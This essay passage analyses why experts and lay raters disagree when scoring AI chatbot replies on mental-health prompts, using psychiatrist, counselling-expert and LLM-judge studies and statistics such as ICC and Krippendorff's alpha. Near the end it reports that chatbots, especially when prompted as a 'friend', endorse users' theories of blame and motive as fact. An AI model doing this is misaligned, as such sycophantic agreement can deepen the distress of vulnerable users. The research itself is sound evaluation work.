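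People draw two conclusions of different strength from these premises. The weak claim is that researchers should keep each rater's score. The strong claim is that some replies have no single correct score at all. (Cabitza and colleagues use the same two words for something else. Their "weak perspectivism" means collecting many labels and then merging them, and their "strong perspectivism" means keeping them all through training and testing, which is only the weak claim here.)

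The weak claim is easy to accept. Even if one rater is right and the others are wrong, a researcher often can't tell which, so throwing away the separate scores destroys evidence. The radiology figures support only this claim, since disagreement about whether a bone is fractured doesn't make it a matter of opinion.

The strong claim holds only if some raters would still disagree when they knew everything relevant about the recipient. If raters learned that the woman crying at work wanted only to get through her meeting, many would presumably come to prefer the brief practical reply, which suggests that there was a best answer and they lacked the information to find it. Other disagreements look harder to explain this way. A man may want reassurance and feel better for it, but put off seeing a doctor because of it. Two raters who knew all this could still disagree because one cares more about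 his relief tonight and the other about his treatment next year.

Aroyo and Welty go further and hold that outside mathematics truth is entirely relative, and closest to agreement and consensus. If consensus literally made a label true, the one rater in ten who noticed that a reply was dismissive would be wrong by definition, yet protecting such raters is one of the main reasons for being a perspectivist. Their comparison of experts with the crowd also treats some labels as correct, because an accuracy score needs a reference answer. Their claim is more plausible if it is limited to questions where reasonable values conflict.

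Many people who study data labelling now support this view. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) searched research from seven computing venues between 2020 and 2025 and narrowed 30,897 records to about 3,000. They call the pursuit of a single ground truth a "consensus trap" that treats human disagreement as technical noise.

Cabitza and colleagues acknowledge that using more raters takes more time and money, and they suggest at least 12 for a yes-or-no question if a statistically significant majority is to emerge. They also acknowledge that most learning methods require one label per example, and that a model is harder to test when there is no agreed answer. Some of the differences among raters will also come from inattention or mistakes. They list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem, and ask when it is possible at all. This is a serious gap, because premise 2 is about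 competent raters who have made no mistake, and such raters can't be identified from the scores alone.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct evidence that experts hold different standards for AI replies. Its three raters were certified psychiatrists, so a lack of clinical training is unlikely to explain the results. Rater A is a child and adolescent psychiatrist with four years of clinical experience, Rater B treats adults and has 13 years, and Rater C treats both groups and has eight.

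The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users. The messages covered ten risks, such as that a reply might support suicidal thoughts, collude with delusions or punish behaviour that comes from ADHD. For each risk, the researchers used three levels of severity and three levels of how directly the user described the problem. Four language models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) answered every message, producing 360 replies.

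The psychiatrists attended a 90-minute calibration session on the task and the meaning of the scale points. They then scored each reply alone, from 1 to 5 on eight factors, with the user's message and the full rubric on the screen. The table shows the single-rater ICC and each psychiatrist's mean score.

| Factor | ICC | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
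| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every ICC is well under 0.40, the level below which Jafari and colleagues class reliability as poor. Averaging all three psychiatrists' scores raises reliability to between 0.223 and 0.556, but no factor reaches the 0.60 they would call good. For boundaries, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, which means the psychiatrists disagreed more than they would by chance, although a consistent difference in strictness can push alpha below zero by itself, as the next section explains.

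Much of the disagreement was in the same direction, with Rater A scoring higher than Rater C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. On the boundaries factor, Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A gave a 4.

The psychiatrists also disagreed more about some risks than others. Jafari and colleagues measured disagreement as the average distance between each score and the mean of the three scores for the same reply. This distance was 0.602 for replies that might reinforce hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm, 0.564 for delusions and 0.461 for ADHD. They most emphasized the disagreement about suicide and self-harm, where they had expected safety rules to be clearer, but disagreement was slightly higher for hallucinations.

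The psychiatrists disagreed more about suicidal thoughts than about ADHD by 0.137 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.024 to 0.256. The difference is probably real but small. One psychiatrist moving a single point further from two colleagues who agree, on two or three of the eight factors, would be enough to produce it. So the psychiatrists disagreed nearly as much about ADHD as about suicide. The suicide figure is worrying because of the harm a bad reply could do.

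Disagreement also varied by model. On empathy, the average distance was 0.684 for Grok-4's replies and 0.500 for the other models'. On boundaries, the psychiatrists disagreed most about GPT-5's replies, at 0.921. So a developer can't assume that raters who agree about one system's replies will agree about another's.

### The direction of the harm scales

Jafari and colleagues describe the two harm scales in contradictory ways. In their results, they treat a higher score as more harm, and so conclude that Rater C found the replies both the most harmful and the least adequate. They take this as a sign of a coherent outlook.

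In the rubric, a severity score of 1 means death or irreversible harm is likely, and a 5 means no foreseeable harm. The likelihood scale also runs from near-certain harm at 1 to none at 5. The psychiatrists had these descriptions in front of them as they scored, so Rater C almost certainly saw the least danger in the replies and Rater B the most.

After the correction, the scores no longer support the claim that Rater C was strict because of a general sense of danger. A psychiatrist can consistently think that a reply will do no harm and also that it is cold and fails to explain what the user is talking to. Rater C was also not the harshest of the three on every factor, since Rater B gave the lowest scores on both harm factors.

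### What the psychiatrists said they were looking for

The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. They concluded that each had a different clinical framework, meaning a set of priorities for judging responses.

Rater A put safety first and began by asking "could this hurt someone?" Rater A generally passed replies that avoided active harm, even if they missed a chance to help. Rater B cared most about engagement and could fail a safe reply if it was so cold or generic that the person closed the chat and never tried again. Rater C stressed culture and stage of development, and warned that a reply that suits one community might be completely wrong for another.

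These priorities might lead the raters to judge the three replies to the woman at work differently. Rater A would probably pass all of them, since none puts her in danger. Rater B might well mark down the instruction to ring her mum and apologise, because someone in tears could easily give up on a chatbot after that answer. Rater C would presumably want to know what a public quarrel with a sister means in this woman's family before calling any of the three appropriate.

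All three raters described their approach as biopsychosocial, which means attending to biological, psychological and social causes together, and all three practise cognitive behavioural therapy. Their frameworks seem to differ because each rater has come to worry about different things, not because they belong to rival schools of psychiatry. That makes the differences harder to predict from a CV, and makes hiring raters with matching qualifications less likely to produce agreement.

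The interviews explain some of the scores better than others. Rater A's leniency makes sense for someone who mainly wants to rule out harm. Rater C's concern with culture is harder to see in the scores, because the researchers varied the severity and directness of the messages but not the users' cultures, and the rubric had no factor for culture. The psychiatrists also gave their reasons after they had finished scoring, so they may have sincerely described principles that had little effect on their scores.

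### Whether a reply must state that it comes from an AI

Rater C gave a reply a high score for boundaries only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not from a professional. Few replies did, which surprised Rater C and explains the low scores. Rater C thought an explicit reminder was essential because a chatbot can't know how isolated a user is or whom else the user could consult. Rater A was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

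Both positions are defensible, and each has drawbacks for some people. As Jafari and colleagues note, strict boundaries may keep people from relying too heavily on a chatbot but may also drive away people who have little other support. Looser boundaries may keep those people talking but leave them confused about what they are talking to.

The rubric may have made the disagreement look deeper than it was, though. Its level 2 covers both a missing disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment plans. Level 4 requires the reply to state the chatbot's role clearly and to recommend professional care when needed. A reply that recommends seeing a doctor, makes no diagnosis and never mentions being an AI matches half of each description. Rater C could reasonably give it a 2 and Rater A a 4, though if anything Rater C was following the wording more closely.

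A defender of one standard could split this factor, like the question about paraphrasing, into two questions, asking whether a reply mentions that it comes from an AI and whether it oversteps. But even if raters agreed on both, they would still have to decide how much a missing reminder should count against an otherwise good reply. Rater A and Rater C do seem to disagree about that. This conflict of values is probably real, but an alpha of −0.203 is a poor measure of its size.

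### Why more discussion might not help

Researchers often deal with disagreement by adjudication, in which the raters discuss a disputed reply until they settle on one verdict. Jafari and colleagues give three reasons for doubting that this would have worked.

The psychiatrists had already calibrated for 90 minutes, and longer discussion might bring them closer together only by making them conform to the group. This is a fair worry, but 90 minutes is a short time to learn eight five-point scales. The study shows that brief calibration was not enough, but it doesn't show what a month of practice would do.

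The researchers also argue that the psychiatrists understood the rubric but disagreed on principle, so adjudication would force someone to give up a clinical philosophy. The interviews support this for AI reminders, subject to the reservation about the rubric's wording. The evidence is weaker for empathy and validation, where the mean scores of Rater A and Rater C differed by 1.24 points. Rater B named empathy as a priority, but the researchers report no comparable clash between Rater A and Rater C over what empathy requires.

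Their last reason is that adjudication assumes there is a correct answer for discussion to uncover. Rater B told them, "There's no blood test for a good response." This is the strong claim again, and the remark only partly supports it. A disease can be present or absent even when doctors have no blood test for it. Rater A observed that telling someone they are doing fine might feel supportive now but delay treatment for years. If so, the delay is a fact about the reply's effects, even though raters can't see it when they score the reply. Raters who predict different consequences disagree about facts, and a study that followed people for long enough could in principle settle that disagreement. It would not settle disagreement about which consequences matter most.

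Rater B also remarked that two raters may score the same reply differently because each imagines a different person receiving it. In that case, the raters might share a standard but apply it to different people. Adjudication could help a little by having the raters describe whom they imagined, though it couldn't reveal which description was closer to the real recipient.

### Limits of the study and the follow-up poll

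Jafari and colleagues present their results as an existence proof that experts can seriously disagree, and they call for other panels to repeat the work before anyone generalises. Three psychiatrists, all trained in US institutions, can't represent their profession. The rubric was new and needs more validation. The messages were synthetic, and each reply stood alone, whereas in a real conversation a chatbot could ask a question and adjust.

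A further limitation, which matters more for the strong claim, is that each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, so nobody knows how consistent their own scores would have been. If Rater B had rescored the replies a month later and changed half of the scores, much of the disagreement between raters would look like ordinary inconsistency. Rater C's near-constant 2s for boundaries suggest a settled rule, but empathy scores could be much less stable.

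Psychiatrists also disagree when they have more information. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the profession's diagnostic manual in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis. Low agreement about a few paragraphs of chatbot text is therefore not very surprising, and some of the disagreement may have little to do with AI.

The researchers later polled more than 100 psychiatrists at the American Psychiatric Association's annual meeting, and the audience split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026). This makes it less likely that the original three were an unusual group. But Stanford HAI doesn't report the questions or the figures, and an audience poll at a talk about expert disagreement is not a replication. Stanford HAI also refers to "the three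 clinical frameworks in use today", which goes well beyond the evidence. The researchers found one framework for each of the three psychiatrists they interviewed, and might have found more if they had interviewed more people.

Researchers already use experts' ratings to check automated safety tests. For example, a validation study with Kate Bentley of Spring Health as corresponding author compares human experts' safety ratings with those from VERA-MH, an automated evaluation of how chatbots detect and respond to suicide risk. If other clinicians differ as much as these three did, the result of such a comparison will depend partly on which clinicians the researchers ask.

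## Whether low agreement means error, leniency or conflict

Jafari and colleagues pooled all eight factors and got a single-rater ICC of 0.269 for their three psychiatrists. They conclude that about 27% of the variance in the scores reflects real differences between replies, and that the other 73% reflects "rater disagreement and measurement error". That 73% could have several sources, because the ICC falls when one psychiatrist misreads replies, scores everything more strictly than the others, or wants something different from a reply than they do. More careful rating would reduce the misreading, and a simple adjustment would correct for the strictness, but neither would change what a psychiatrist wants from a reply.

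### Splitting the variance

Each score is the sum of several parts:

score = overall average + reply quality + rater leniency + rater-by-reply interaction + random error

Reply quality is how far above or below the average reply raters in general place a reply. Leniency is how far one rater scores above or below the others across all replies. The interaction is a rater's liking or dislike for one reply beyond what the reply's quality and the rater's leniency predict. If a rater dislikes the reply telling the woman at work to ring her mum far more than those two predict, and would dislike it just as much next month, the extra dislike is part of the interaction. Random error is whatever would change if the same rater scored the same reply again, such as the effect of tiredness or of wavering between a 3 and a 4.

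The single-rater ICC for absolute agreement is then a share of the variance:

ICC = reply variance / (reply + leniency + interaction + error variance)

The two main views of disagreement differ most over the interaction between rater and reply. Training should shrink it if trained raters can apply one standard, but much of it should remain if competent raters hold different standards. A large interaction doesn't by itself prove a conflict of values, because it can also come from a rater who consistently makes the same mistake, such as counting every warm phrase as validation.

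Researchers can separate these parts only if they collect the scores in the right way.

| Design | What it separates | What it leaves mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Each rater scores different replies | Almost nothing | Good replies and lenient raters |
| Crossed: every rater scores every reply once | Reply quality and leniency | Interaction and random error |
| Crossed, with the same raters rescoring some replies later | All four sources of variance | Little, if raters have forgotten their earlier scores |

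Suppose a crossed study leaves a variance of 0.60 after removing reply quality and leniency. The researchers ask the raters to score some replies again, and the squared difference between a rater's two scores for a reply averages 0.40. Random error is half of that, or 0.20, because both scores contain error. The remaining 0.40 of the variance is the interaction. The psychiatrists' scores can't be split this way because no psychiatrist rated a reply twice.

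Educational testing has two established tools for this work. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring by language models, describes one of them, generalizability theory, as a way to divide the variance among raters, tasks and occasions and then predict how reliable other designs would be. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies it to the scores that two human and seven AI raters gave 30 writers. Its model has seven sources of variance. The last combines the three-way interaction of writer, task and rater with leftover error, for the same reason as in the table.

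The other tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre introduced in 1989. It predicts how likely a rater is to give one score and not the score just below it. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits this version to ratings of summaries:

log(probability of score c + 1 / probability of score c) = quality − rater severity − severity of the criterion − threshold for that step

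If one rater is one unit more severe than another, the stricter rater's odds of giving the higher of two adjacent scores are about 2.7 times smaller. The model also allows the step from 2 to 3 to be easier than the step from 4 to 5, whereas an ICC treats the steps as equal.

The basic model assumes that a rater is equally strict with everything, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) warns may be unrealistic. Researchers can relax the assumption by adding interaction terms. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), nine language models answered ten survey items about hate speech, and 30 of the 90 model-by-item terms were significant. A single leniency score for Rater C would also be misleading, because Rater C was strict about boundaries but not about harm.

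### A constant gap between two raters

Two raters can rank replies in exactly the same order and still have a very low agreement coefficient. In an invented example, rater C always scores two points below rater A, while rater D has the same average as A but ranks the replies in the opposite order.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| **C** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
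| **D** | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

For A and C, the mean square between replies is 1.33, the mean square between raters is 8, and nothing is left over. The absolute-agreement formula gives

ICC = 1.33 / (1.33 + (2/4) × 8) = 1.33 / 5.33 = 0.25

The consistency ICC omits the term for raters, so it is 1.33 / 1.33 = 1. Differences between replies account for 0.67 of the variance and leniency accounts for 2, which is three quarters of the total.

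Krippendorff's alpha is lower still. A and C always differ by two points, so the squared difference between their scores for each reply is 4. The average squared difference across all possible pairs of the eight scores is only 3.43, because three in seven of those pairs come from the same rater, whose scores are close together. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4/3.43, or −0.17. By this measure the raters agree less than they would by chance, although they never disagree about which of two replies is better.

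A and D have opposed rankings, with an alpha of −0.75 and a consistency ICC of −1. Alpha is negative for both pairs, so its sign can't distinguish a leniency difference from a ranking disagreement. The consistency ICC can, because it is 1 for the pair that differs only in leniency and −1 for A and D.

Whether the gap matters depends on how a developer uses the scores. A developer who wants the best of the four replies can use either A's scores or C's. But if the developer blocks every reply that scores below 3, A's scores would let all four through and C's would let through only one.

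### The psychiatrists' scores for boundaries

For boundaries and disclaimers, alpha was −0.203 (95% confidence interval −0.244 to −0.160). Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that "when one rater scored high, others systematically scored low". That is true of the averages, since Rater A's was far above Rater C's, but it doesn't mean that the psychiatrists ranked the replies in opposite orders.

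Their ICC for the same factor, 0.087 (interval 0.051 to 0.123), suggests otherwise. In a crossed design, an ICC is above zero only if, averaged over the pairs of raters, their scores for the same replies tend to rise and fall together. Here they did, though weakly. The other three factors with a negative alpha, which were empathy (alpha −0.024), likelihood of harm (−0.014) and severity of harm (−0.001), also had positive ICCs.

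Rater C gave 92% of the replies a 2 and so barely ranked them. The other raters therefore disagreed with Rater C mostly about how high the scores should be, rather than about which replies were better.

Jafari and colleagues don't report a consistency ICC, but their published figures allow a rough estimate. The psychiatrists' three averages imply a leniency variance of about 0.82. If each psychiatrist's scores had a variance of 0.4 around their own average, an ICC of 0.087 would imply a reply variance of about 0.11 and a consistency ICC of about 0.27. Assumed variances from 0.3 to 0.6, a range that roughly fits the published counts for Raters A and C, give a consistency ICC between about 0.2 and 0.3. Leniency therefore probably accounts for more than half the variance in these scores and explains the negative alpha, but agreement would still be poor without it.

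The distances between scores support the same conclusion. If the psychiatrists had differed only in strictness, their boundaries scores would have averaged 0.69 points from the mean. The actual average was 0.758 for Grok-4's replies, so strictness could account for most of it. It was 0.921 for GPT-5's, so those replies seem to have either widened the gap in strictness or caused some other disagreement.

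But "leniency" describes only the pattern of the scores, and a conflict of values can produce the same pattern. Nearly all the replies lacked the AI reminder that Rater C required, so the conflict appeared as strictness. If half of the replies had included the reminder, Rater C would presumably have scored those much higher, while Rater A might have scored both kinds about the same. The conflict would then have appeared as an interaction between rater and reply.

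### What averaging can fix

Researchers often respond to low agreement by hiring more raters and averaging their scores. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average of k raters from the reliability r of one:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a single rater's reliability (r) is 0.269, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.807 / 1.538 = 0.525 for the average of three raters, the figure that Jafari and colleagues report for their panel. Eight raters would fall just short of 0.75, where Koo and Li's "good" band starts, and nine would reach 0.77. For boundaries, where r is 0.087, a panel would need about 32 psychiatrists to reach 0.75.

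The formula gives the same result whatever the raters disagree about, which can mislead researchers about the best remedy. For example, two panels could have the same single-rater ICC of 0.25 but disagree about different things.

| | Inconsistent panel | Divided panel |
|---|---|---|
| Reply variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Leniency variance | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Interaction variance | 0 | 0.50 |
| Random error variance | 0.60 | 0.10 |
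| Reliability of one rater, one score | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reliability of one rater, average of three scores | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Reliability of three raters, one score each | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Asking the same person three times helps a good deal on the inconsistent panel, where much of the error cancels out, but hardly at all on the divided panel, where each rater gives nearly the same answer every time. Hiring three raters brings both panels to 0.50, but on the divided panel the average combines differing opinions that the raters would still hold.

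A reliable average can therefore be a score that no rater would endorse. Suppose a developer hires six raters like A for every four like D. The four replies will average 4.2, 4, 4 and 3.8, and with enough raters that order will be very repeatable. It matches A's order, with smaller gaps between the scores, and puts D's favourite reply last. With equal numbers of each, every reply would average 4, and the developer might conclude that the replies were equally good, although every rater preferred some to others.

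The boundaries rubric has a similar problem. Rater A gave one reply a 4 and Rater C gave it a 2. The midpoint, 3, is the rubric's score for a mildly over-directive reply with a partial disclaimer, but neither psychiatrist had described the reply that way.

Averaging does no such harm when raters differ only in leniency. The averages for A and C are 4, 3, 3 and 2, which match neither rater's scores but keep the order both raters chose. Averages can erase a clinician's standard, as Jafari and colleagues say, but a low coefficient alone doesn't show that this has happened.

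### Fifteen counselling experts in Japan

In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) also found low agreement among experts, this time about whole conversations in Japanese. They had AI counsellors hold 18 sessions with AI clients about problems at work. Six sessions used GPT-4-turbo with only a brief instruction to be supportive and encouraging. Six used the same model with a structured procedure that required two reflections before each question, and six used Claude 3 Opus with that procedure.

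Fifteen counselling experts scored the sessions from 1 to 5 on five scales. Four of the scales came from motivational interviewing, including "change talk" (how well the counsellor drew out the client's reasons for changing) and "sustain talk" (how well the counsellor softened the client's reasons for staying the same). The table shows the published ICCs for one expert and for the average of all 15. Its last column uses the Spearman-Brown formula to estimate the ICC for an average of nine experts.

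| Scale | One expert | Average of 15 | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change talk | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Sustain talk | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Partnership | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Overall quality | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

Nine is the more realistic number, because only eight to ten of the 15 experts rated each session. Kiuchi and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat the higher ICCs as descriptive summaries of an incomplete set of ratings, not as the reliability of the averages they used.

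The experts also had not calibrated their ratings together. In earlier studies, coders of motivational interviewing received 39 to 40 hours of training, and their agreement on some scales was still only fair. A defender of a single standard can reasonably attribute the Japanese figures to the lack of such training, but the earlier studies make it doubtful that training would resolve all the disagreement.

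Despite the low ICCs, the experts shared some preferences. Each expert who took on a client profile scored all three versions of that client's session, so subtracting one version's score from another's cancels that expert's leniency. For GPT-4-turbo, the experts scored the structured sessions higher than the briefly instructed ones by an average of 0.93 points for empathy (95% interval 0.51 to 1.35) and 1.04 points for partnership (0.60 to 1.48), though some individuals may have preferred the briefly instructed version. So experts can broadly agree about a large difference between two kinds of counselling even when the ICC is 0.20.

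### When the replies are too alike

Unlike the others, the very low ICC for sustain talk is probably due to restricted range, the lack of variety that Koo and Li warn about. Suppose the combined variance from leniency, interaction and error stays at 0.5. If the replies' own variance is 1.0, the ICC is 1.0/1.5, or 0.67. If every reply is fairly good and the replies' variance is only 0.1, the ICC is 0.1/0.6, or 0.17.

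The Japanese scores fit this explanation. The experts' average scores for the three kinds of session ranged from 2.09 to 3.20 for partnership, but only from 2.87 to 3.35 for sustain talk. Individual scores varied about as much on both scales, with standard deviations of 0.81 to 0.97 for partnership and 0.85 to 0.87 for sustain talk. The sessions therefore differed less on sustain talk, but the experts' scores don't seem to have been more scattered.

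The experts said the simulated clients were compliant and showed little resistance, so counsellors had few chances to soften it. Some experts may also have had to guess how to score a skill they had barely seen, which would add real disagreement to the effect of the restricted range.

The psychiatrists' harm scores may have the same problem. Their averages were all towards the harmless end of the two scales, so the ICCs for harm may be low partly because few of the replies were dangerous. That makes the low ICCs weaker evidence that the psychiatrists rated poorly, but a set with few dangerous replies also can't show whether raters would recognise one.

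Restricted range can also lower correlations. Jafari and colleagues found that empathy and boundaries scores correlated at 0.901 for Rater B, 0.397 for Rater A and only 0.051 for Rater C. They infer that the raters had different ideas of how the two factors relate. They may be right, but Rater C's boundaries scores barely varied, so they were unlikely to correlate strongly with anything. Rater B's high correlation is more informative because it suggests that one general impression of a reply determined both scores.

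Researchers can avoid restricted range by including bad replies on purpose, as Kumar and colleagues did. But almost anyone can tell a cruel reply from a kind one, so a high ICC on such a mixture doesn't show that raters can choose between two decent replies, which is the choice developers of current chatbots usually face.

### Model evaluators that repeat their scores

Kiuchi and colleagues also had four language models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5) score every session three times. The human studies lack such repeat ratings. The ICC for a single run ranged from 0.33 to 0.96, depending on the model and scale.

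A model could score consistently and still differ from the experts. GPT-5.5 had a single-run ICC of 0.92 for empathy but scored the sessions 0.99 points higher than the experts, so random error explains very little of that gap. Averaged over the five scales, the typical distance from the experts' mean was 0.60 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.21 for Gemini.

A model with a low ICC may still score sessions almost the same way on every run. Gemini's ICC for overall quality was only 0.51, but its average scores for the three kinds of session were all between 4.72 and 5.00. It gave nearly every session almost full marks, so even tiny changes between runs were large compared with the differences between sessions.

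The models' average scores show both a leniency difference and a ranking disagreement.

| | GPT-4-turbo, brief instruction | GPT-4-turbo, structured | Claude 3 Opus, structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership: experts | 2.09 | 3.20 | 2.96 |
| Partnership: GPT-5.5 | 2.61 | 4.00 | 3.92 |
| Overall quality: experts | 2.39 | 3.22 | 3.25 |
| Overall quality: GPT-5.5 | 4.61 | 4.14 | 4.69 |

For partnership, GPT-5.5 gave higher scores than the experts but ranked the three kinds of session in the same order, so a developer could correct most of the difference by subtracting a constant. That would not work for overall quality, where GPT-5.5 preferred the briefly instructed GPT-4-turbo sessions to the structured ones, while the experts ranked the briefly instructed sessions clearly last. Fable 5 made the same reversal, scoring the briefly instructed sessions 4.44 and the structured ones 3.97. The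 models' written reasons often cited a respectful tone, orderly structure and quick movement towards a plan as strengths, whereas the experts complained of shallow reflection and too much direction.

With only 18 sessions, these comparisons can't establish how the models would score counselling in general, but they show why a developer shouldn't treat three runs of one model as three opinions. Repeated runs can remove some random error but not the model's own scoring tendencies, just as with three scores from one member of the divided panel.

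### A study that could separate the causes

A study could separate error, leniency and conflict by having twelve clinicians each score 60 replies and then rescore 30 of them several weeks later, in a new order and without seeing their earlier scores. This would produce 1,080 scores per question, the same number that the three psychiatrists gave for each factor.

The replies would need to differ in ways that clinicians care about. Some should be cold, some pushy and some good, and half should include a reminder that the reply comes from an AI. A strict rule like Rater C's would then show up as a preference for particular replies, not just as general strictness. The clinicians should also write down their priorities before scoring, unlike the psychiatrists, who explained theirs only afterward.

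If the clinicians often changed their own scores on the second occasion, random error would explain much of the disagreement. If they repeated their scores and differed from each other mainly by a constant amount, leniency would explain it, and researchers could check whether the gaps came from a rule or from a habit of using one end of the scale. A large interaction between clinician and reply that persisted over the weeks would show that the clinicians consistently disagreed about which replies were more appropriate.

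To find out what caused that disagreement, the researchers could randomly assign half of the clinicians to extended training and, for a random half of the messages, add a note explaining what the person wanted. If training reduced the interaction, and trained clinicians then favoured replies that did people more good, that would strongly support the one-standard view. If the notes reduced it, the clinicians had probably been imagining different recipients. If the interaction remained despite both changes, and followed the priorities the clinicians had written down, that would be good evidence that they held different standards. Six clinicians in each training group would be too few to measure the effect of training precisely, so several teams would have to run the same study and pool their scores.

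## Whether clinicians, onlookers or the person addressed should judge

A developer who knows why raters disagree still has to decide whose scores to use. Suppose two counsellors prefer the feeling-first reply to the woman crying at work, most of a lay panel prefer the advice to ring her mum, and the woman herself wanted the brief reply about cold water and the meeting. Each has some claim to be the proper judge.

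Clinicians can claim to know what helps over time. They see patients again after advising them, so they have had chances to learn that a comforting remark sometimes keeps a person from making progress. Lay onlookers can claim to resemble chatbot users, most of whom also have no clinical training. Only the recipient can claim to know how the reply felt.

These claims could all be true at once. A reply might comfort the woman tonight, look kind to most strangers and still leave her on worse terms with her sister a month later. But researchers usually collect only ratings, and a clinician's rating is at best a prediction of that later effect.

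### Soothing, reframing and endorsing

Some of the best recent evidence for relying on clinical training comes from Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*. They looked for endorsement, a fault that users might enjoy. A chatbot endorses when it agrees with the user's account of causes or blame, as distinct from acknowledging the user's feelings. "It makes sense that you're in tears" acknowledges a feeling, whereas "Your sister wants to turn the family against you" endorses a theory about the sister that the chatbot cannot verify. The concern about endorsement comes partly from research on co-rumination, in which friends support each other while repeatedly going over the same troubles, and their distress can grow.

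Chi and colleagues, whose team included a clinical psychologist, wrote a rubric of nine behaviours. For each behaviour, the rater decides whether it is present and, if so, scores its strength from 1 to 4. The team applied factor analysis, which groups items whose scores rise and fall together, to 8,930 chatbot replies and found that the nine behaviours fell into three groups.

| Factor | Behaviours | Invented example for the woman at work |
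|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Validating feelings; calming; affirming the person's worth | "Of course you're upset. You only have to get through the next hour." |
| Reframe | Offering another interpretation; explaining a psychological pattern; disputing the person's judgement of blame | "Could your sister have been upset on your mum's behalf?" |
| Endorse | Agreeing about who is to blame; stating guesses about motives or the future as fact; raising the emotional temperature | "She did it to humiliate you, and she'll do it again." |

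Endorsement was almost unrelated to soothing (correlation 0.04) and to reframing (−0.10). A warm reply was therefore about as likely to take sides as a cool one, so a rater can't judge endorsement from tone. These correlations are based on scores from two language models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5.

GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the replies, answering 2,991 Reddit posts in three ways: with no special instruction, as a close friend and as a licensed therapist. It was more soothing in both roles than by default, by 0.35 standard deviations as a friend and 0.48 as a therapist. But as a friend it endorsed more (+0.21) and reframed slightly less (−0.08), while as a therapist it endorsed less (−0.10) and reframed more (+0.22).

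The differences were modest. The share of replies that presented guesses about motives or outcomes as fact was 13 percentage points higher for the friend than for the therapist, and the share that agreed about blame was 7 points higher. The friend seldom did either by sounding outraged. People who were venting also got more endorsement than people seeking advice, and the gap between friend and therapist was wider for venting, so a person who vents to a chatbot "friend" will tend to get the most agreement.

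### How far trained and lay raters agreed

Two raters from a university's professional counselling programme scored 60 of the replies without knowing which role had produced them. Chi and colleagues also recruited 94 US adults online, who each read one post and the three replies to it. About three of these lay raters scored each reply, and they learned only afterwards that a machine had written it.

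| | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two trained raters (weighted kappa) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Reliability of one lay rater (ICC) | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Agreement of the lay average with the trained average (weighted kappa) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Share of behaviours seen by both trained raters that a lay majority also saw | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| Share of behaviours ruled out by both trained raters that a lay majority also ruled out | 59% | 80% | 86% |

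Kappa with quadratic weights behaves much like an absolute-agreement ICC, so the first two rows are roughly comparable. Some of the gap between them arises because each lay rater saw only one post, so a lenient rater pushed up all the scores for that post, which lowers the ICC. That problem should affect all three factors, though, so it doesn't explain why endorsement was so much lower than the others. Its 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 0.19, which is compatible with no agreement.

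The 60% figure for endorsement comes from 18 of 30 instances, with an interval from 42% to 75%. Chi and colleagues conclude that evaluation by lay preference has a blind spot.

The last two rows allow a different interpretation. Lay majorities caught most of the soothing, but they also saw soothing in 41% of the cases where both trained raters ruled it out. They missed more of the endorsement but raised few false alarms. Averaging the two percentages in each column gives 72.5% for soothing, 73.5% for reframing and 73% for endorsement. By that measure, lay raters were about equally good at telling presence from absence on all three factors, but were more reluctant to report endorsement. A developer who wanted to catch more endorsement could flag a reply when only one of three lay raters reports it, rather than requiring two, and accept more false alarms.

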